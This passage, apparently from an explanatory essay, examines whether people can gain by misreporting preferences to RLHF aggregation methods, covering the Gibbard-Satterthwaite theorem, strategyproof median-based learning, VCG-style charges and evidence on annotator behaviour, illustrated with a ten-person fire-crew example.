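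### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Switching to another voting rule does not solve the problem in general. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, if it meets these conditions:

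- Voters may submit any ranking of the options.
- The rule picks a single winner for every combination of rankings, without using chance.
- At least three different options can win.

A strategyproof rule becomes possible if any of these conditions is dropped. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. If the rule may use chance, the crew can pick one of the ten people at random and follow that person's first choice. Nobody then gains by lying, but both groups do worse than under M.

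The crew can also restrict the rankings. If everyone weighs the same two values, the crew can use the median weight on procedure, which the four cannot change, whatever weights they claim. But the median leads to P, even though everyone is honest.

### What honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses small examples to show that people can also gain by lying to methods that learn separate rewards and combine them. In one example, option A scores 0.5 on each of two features, and option B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One participant cares only about the first feature, and the other gives each feature a weight of 0.5. If both answer honestly, the minimum rule picks A, which each of them scores at 0.5. If the first participant pretends to give the second feature a weight of −1, their score for A appears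 to be 0. The rule then picks B, which the first participant actually scores at 0.75.

A similar lie works against Zhong and colleagues' method when it maximises the sum. Requiring the weights to be positive and sum to one, as the clustering method SVSL does, would have blocked both lies.

In the worst case, a single liar can reduce total welfare from close to its maximum to almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine an option that is nearly worthless to everyone but has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. One participant slightly prefers this option and claims to care intensely about the feature, so the program picks that option. The lie works because the liar's claimed weight is as large as everyone else's true weights combined, so putting people on a common scale would limit the damage.

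Preventing lies altogether can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k participants and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method reaches at most 1/k of the best possible average score in the worst case. In their worst case, each participant scores a different favourite at 1, a shared alternative just below 1, and everything else close to 0. Gibbard's theorem, in the version that allows chance, implies that a strategyproof method can only draw lots among rules that each follow one fixed person or choose from a fixed pair of options. Following one person selects a favourite that everyone else scores close to 0, even though the shared alternative would satisfy everybody.

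With ten people, the loss can therefore reach 90 per cent. The fire crew would lose much less, because following a randomly drawn member gives an average score of 0.49, or 82 per cent of what M gives.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and use medians. Their method has three steps:

1. The program estimates each participant's weights on d known features from that person's own comparisons, along with a range of weights that the answers leave plausible.
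2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across participants, and repeats this for every combination of plausible weights.
3. It chooses the policy whose lowest score under any of these medians is highest.

The added assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. This amounts to a vote between two outcomes for each feature, and no one gains by answering falsely in such a vote. The fire crew case doesn't meet this assumption. If it did, some course of action would score 1 on both procedure and rescue, and the two groups would have nothing to disagree about.

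Because the program has to estimate the weights, a participant may still gain a little by lying. With n comparisons per person, and ignoring logarithms, the gain is at most proportional to

κ √(d/n)

so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The factor κ is smaller when the participant's comparisons cover the features of every possible policy. Covering only the best policy isn't enough, because a lie could lead the program to any of them.

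The researchers also claim that the policy approaches the one with the highest average score as the numbers of participants and comparisons grow. Their proof treats the median weight as approaching the average weight in a large crowd, which is true of symmetric populations but not in general. If 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 per cent give it −0.9, the median is positive but the average is −0.3. The method will then reward the feature when it should penalise it, however large the crowd. The preprint extends the guarantees from single choices to trajectories but reports no experiments.

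### Charging people for their influence

Another defence is to make people worse off if they lie. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park and colleagues ask participants to state a probability for each option instead of comparing pairs. In their example, one person gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and everyone else gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The program takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the two so that they sum to one, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the first person instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result is the 0.6 and 0.4 they wanted, no matter how many people disagree.

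To prevent this, they adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. Let d(Pⱼ, q) be the distance between participant j's reported probabilities and a collective result q. The program chooses the q that minimises the sum of these distances, and charges participant i

cᵢ = Σ d(Pⱼ, q) − min over q′ of Σ d(Pⱼ, q′)

where both sums run over everyone except i. This is the harm that i's participation does to the others. Participant i's total loss is the charge plus the distance between q and their true opinion. The second term of the charge doesn't depend on i's report, so i wants the program to minimise everyone's combined distance, with i's true opinion included. An honest report makes it do exactly that.

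The same mechanism works with rewards. Suppose the fire crew maximises the sum of reported scores, and a point is worth one euro to everybody. If all ten are honest, M wins and nobody pays, because M would still win if any one of them were left out. If five of the six claim to care only about procedure, P wins by 6.1 to 6.0. Each liar gains 0.1 euros in value but pays 0.3, so lying leaves each of them 0.2 euros worse off.

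But if all six lie, P wins by 6.4 to 6.0. If any one of them were left out, P and M would tie, so no single liar changes the others' best total and nobody pays. The mechanism protects against individuals who lie alone but not against groups that coordinate.

It also requires people to value money in comparable ways and to accept being charged for their opinions. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as a tax, or a company could deduct them from annotators' pay. Their experiments test personalised reward models on real annotators' comparisons of text summaries, but do not test the payments.

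### When lying pays

People have less to gain from lying when the resulting policy applies only to them. The table compares the four approaches for the fire crew, assuming that people answer without error. In the second row, each group could follow its own policy, as drivers can.

| How the program uses the answers | Honest result | False answers that pay | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | P | The four claim to prefer M to R | M |
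| A policy for each cluster | P for the six, R for the four | None about priorities | – |
| Sum of separate rewards, weights summing to one | M | The six claim to care only about procedure | P |
| One of many rewards, drawn in proportion to its support | P at 60% of fires, R at 40% | None | – |

With separate policies, people who misstate their priorities usually just get a policy that suits them less. But the clusters share a grounding, which the program learns from everyone's answers about each value. Suppose residents of a quiet street want less traffic and claim that routes past their homes are unsafe. If enough residents do this, the policies of all clusters that give weight to safety will avoid the street. The lie does the residents little harm, since their own trips have to end there anyway. The program may detect that people disagree about safety, but it can't determine that some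 are lying. Letting experts define the values would prevent this, unless the experts also had a reason to lie.

With a random draw, the lie that works against a pooled reward backfires. If the four claim to prefer M to R, the crew will follow M instead of R at 40 per cent of fires, and the four's expected score will fall from 0.42 to 0.30. Other ways of using a range of rewards do give people reason to lie. If the program judges each option by its lowest plausible score, participants gain by claiming to hate everything except their favourite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a policy that is not fully strategyproof, but the paper proves a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting. Under its assumptions, each group does best to name its true first choice.

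### Whether real people do it

There seems to be no published evidence that real annotators misreport their comparisons to steer a reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls annotators strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but it cites only the theoretical result about Borda count as support.

The closest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI system the habits they wanted it to have. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts between one and six dollars, according to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training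 AI*. A related paper by the same researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that people would give up money to make a system fairer.

These people were thinking about what a system would learn from them, as someone must to answer strategically. But they were not competing with a group that wanted something else, and their choices may have honestly shown how they wanted the system to behave.

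A typical annotator also has little reason to lie. Contractors who follow a task description may never use the system they help train, and one person's answers are a tiny part of a large dataset. Contractors also rarely know how the program will combine the answers or what others will say. A crew of ten who must live with the result and know one another's views have a motive to answer falsely and the information to do it effectively.

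Careless answers are much better documented than deliberately false ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data on language models, the majority's judgement about harm reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

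Filters for inconsistency won't catch people who lie consistently. The four who claim to prefer M to R, and R to P, can give the same answers every time. Honest people who give procedure a weight of 0.45 and rescue 0.55 would answer exactly as these four do, so no analysis of the comparisons alone can expose them.

Payments meant to encourage careful answers can create a reason to lie. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists output agreement as a way to elicit honest opinions when nobody knows the right answer. In its simplest form, it pays people for giving the same answer as another participant chosen at random. When comparing P with M, each of the four people in the minority would match three of the nine others by answering honestly and six by siding with the majority.

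An experimenter could separate strategy from carelessness by varying how the decision is made. She would tell half of the participants that a pooled reward will be used to choose one course for everybody, and tell them how the others are likely to answer. She would tell the other half that one randomly chosen person will decide alone, which removes any reason to lie. Careless mistakes should be about equally common in both halves, so if many more people in the first half ranked a compromise above their favourite, the difference would probably be due to strategy.
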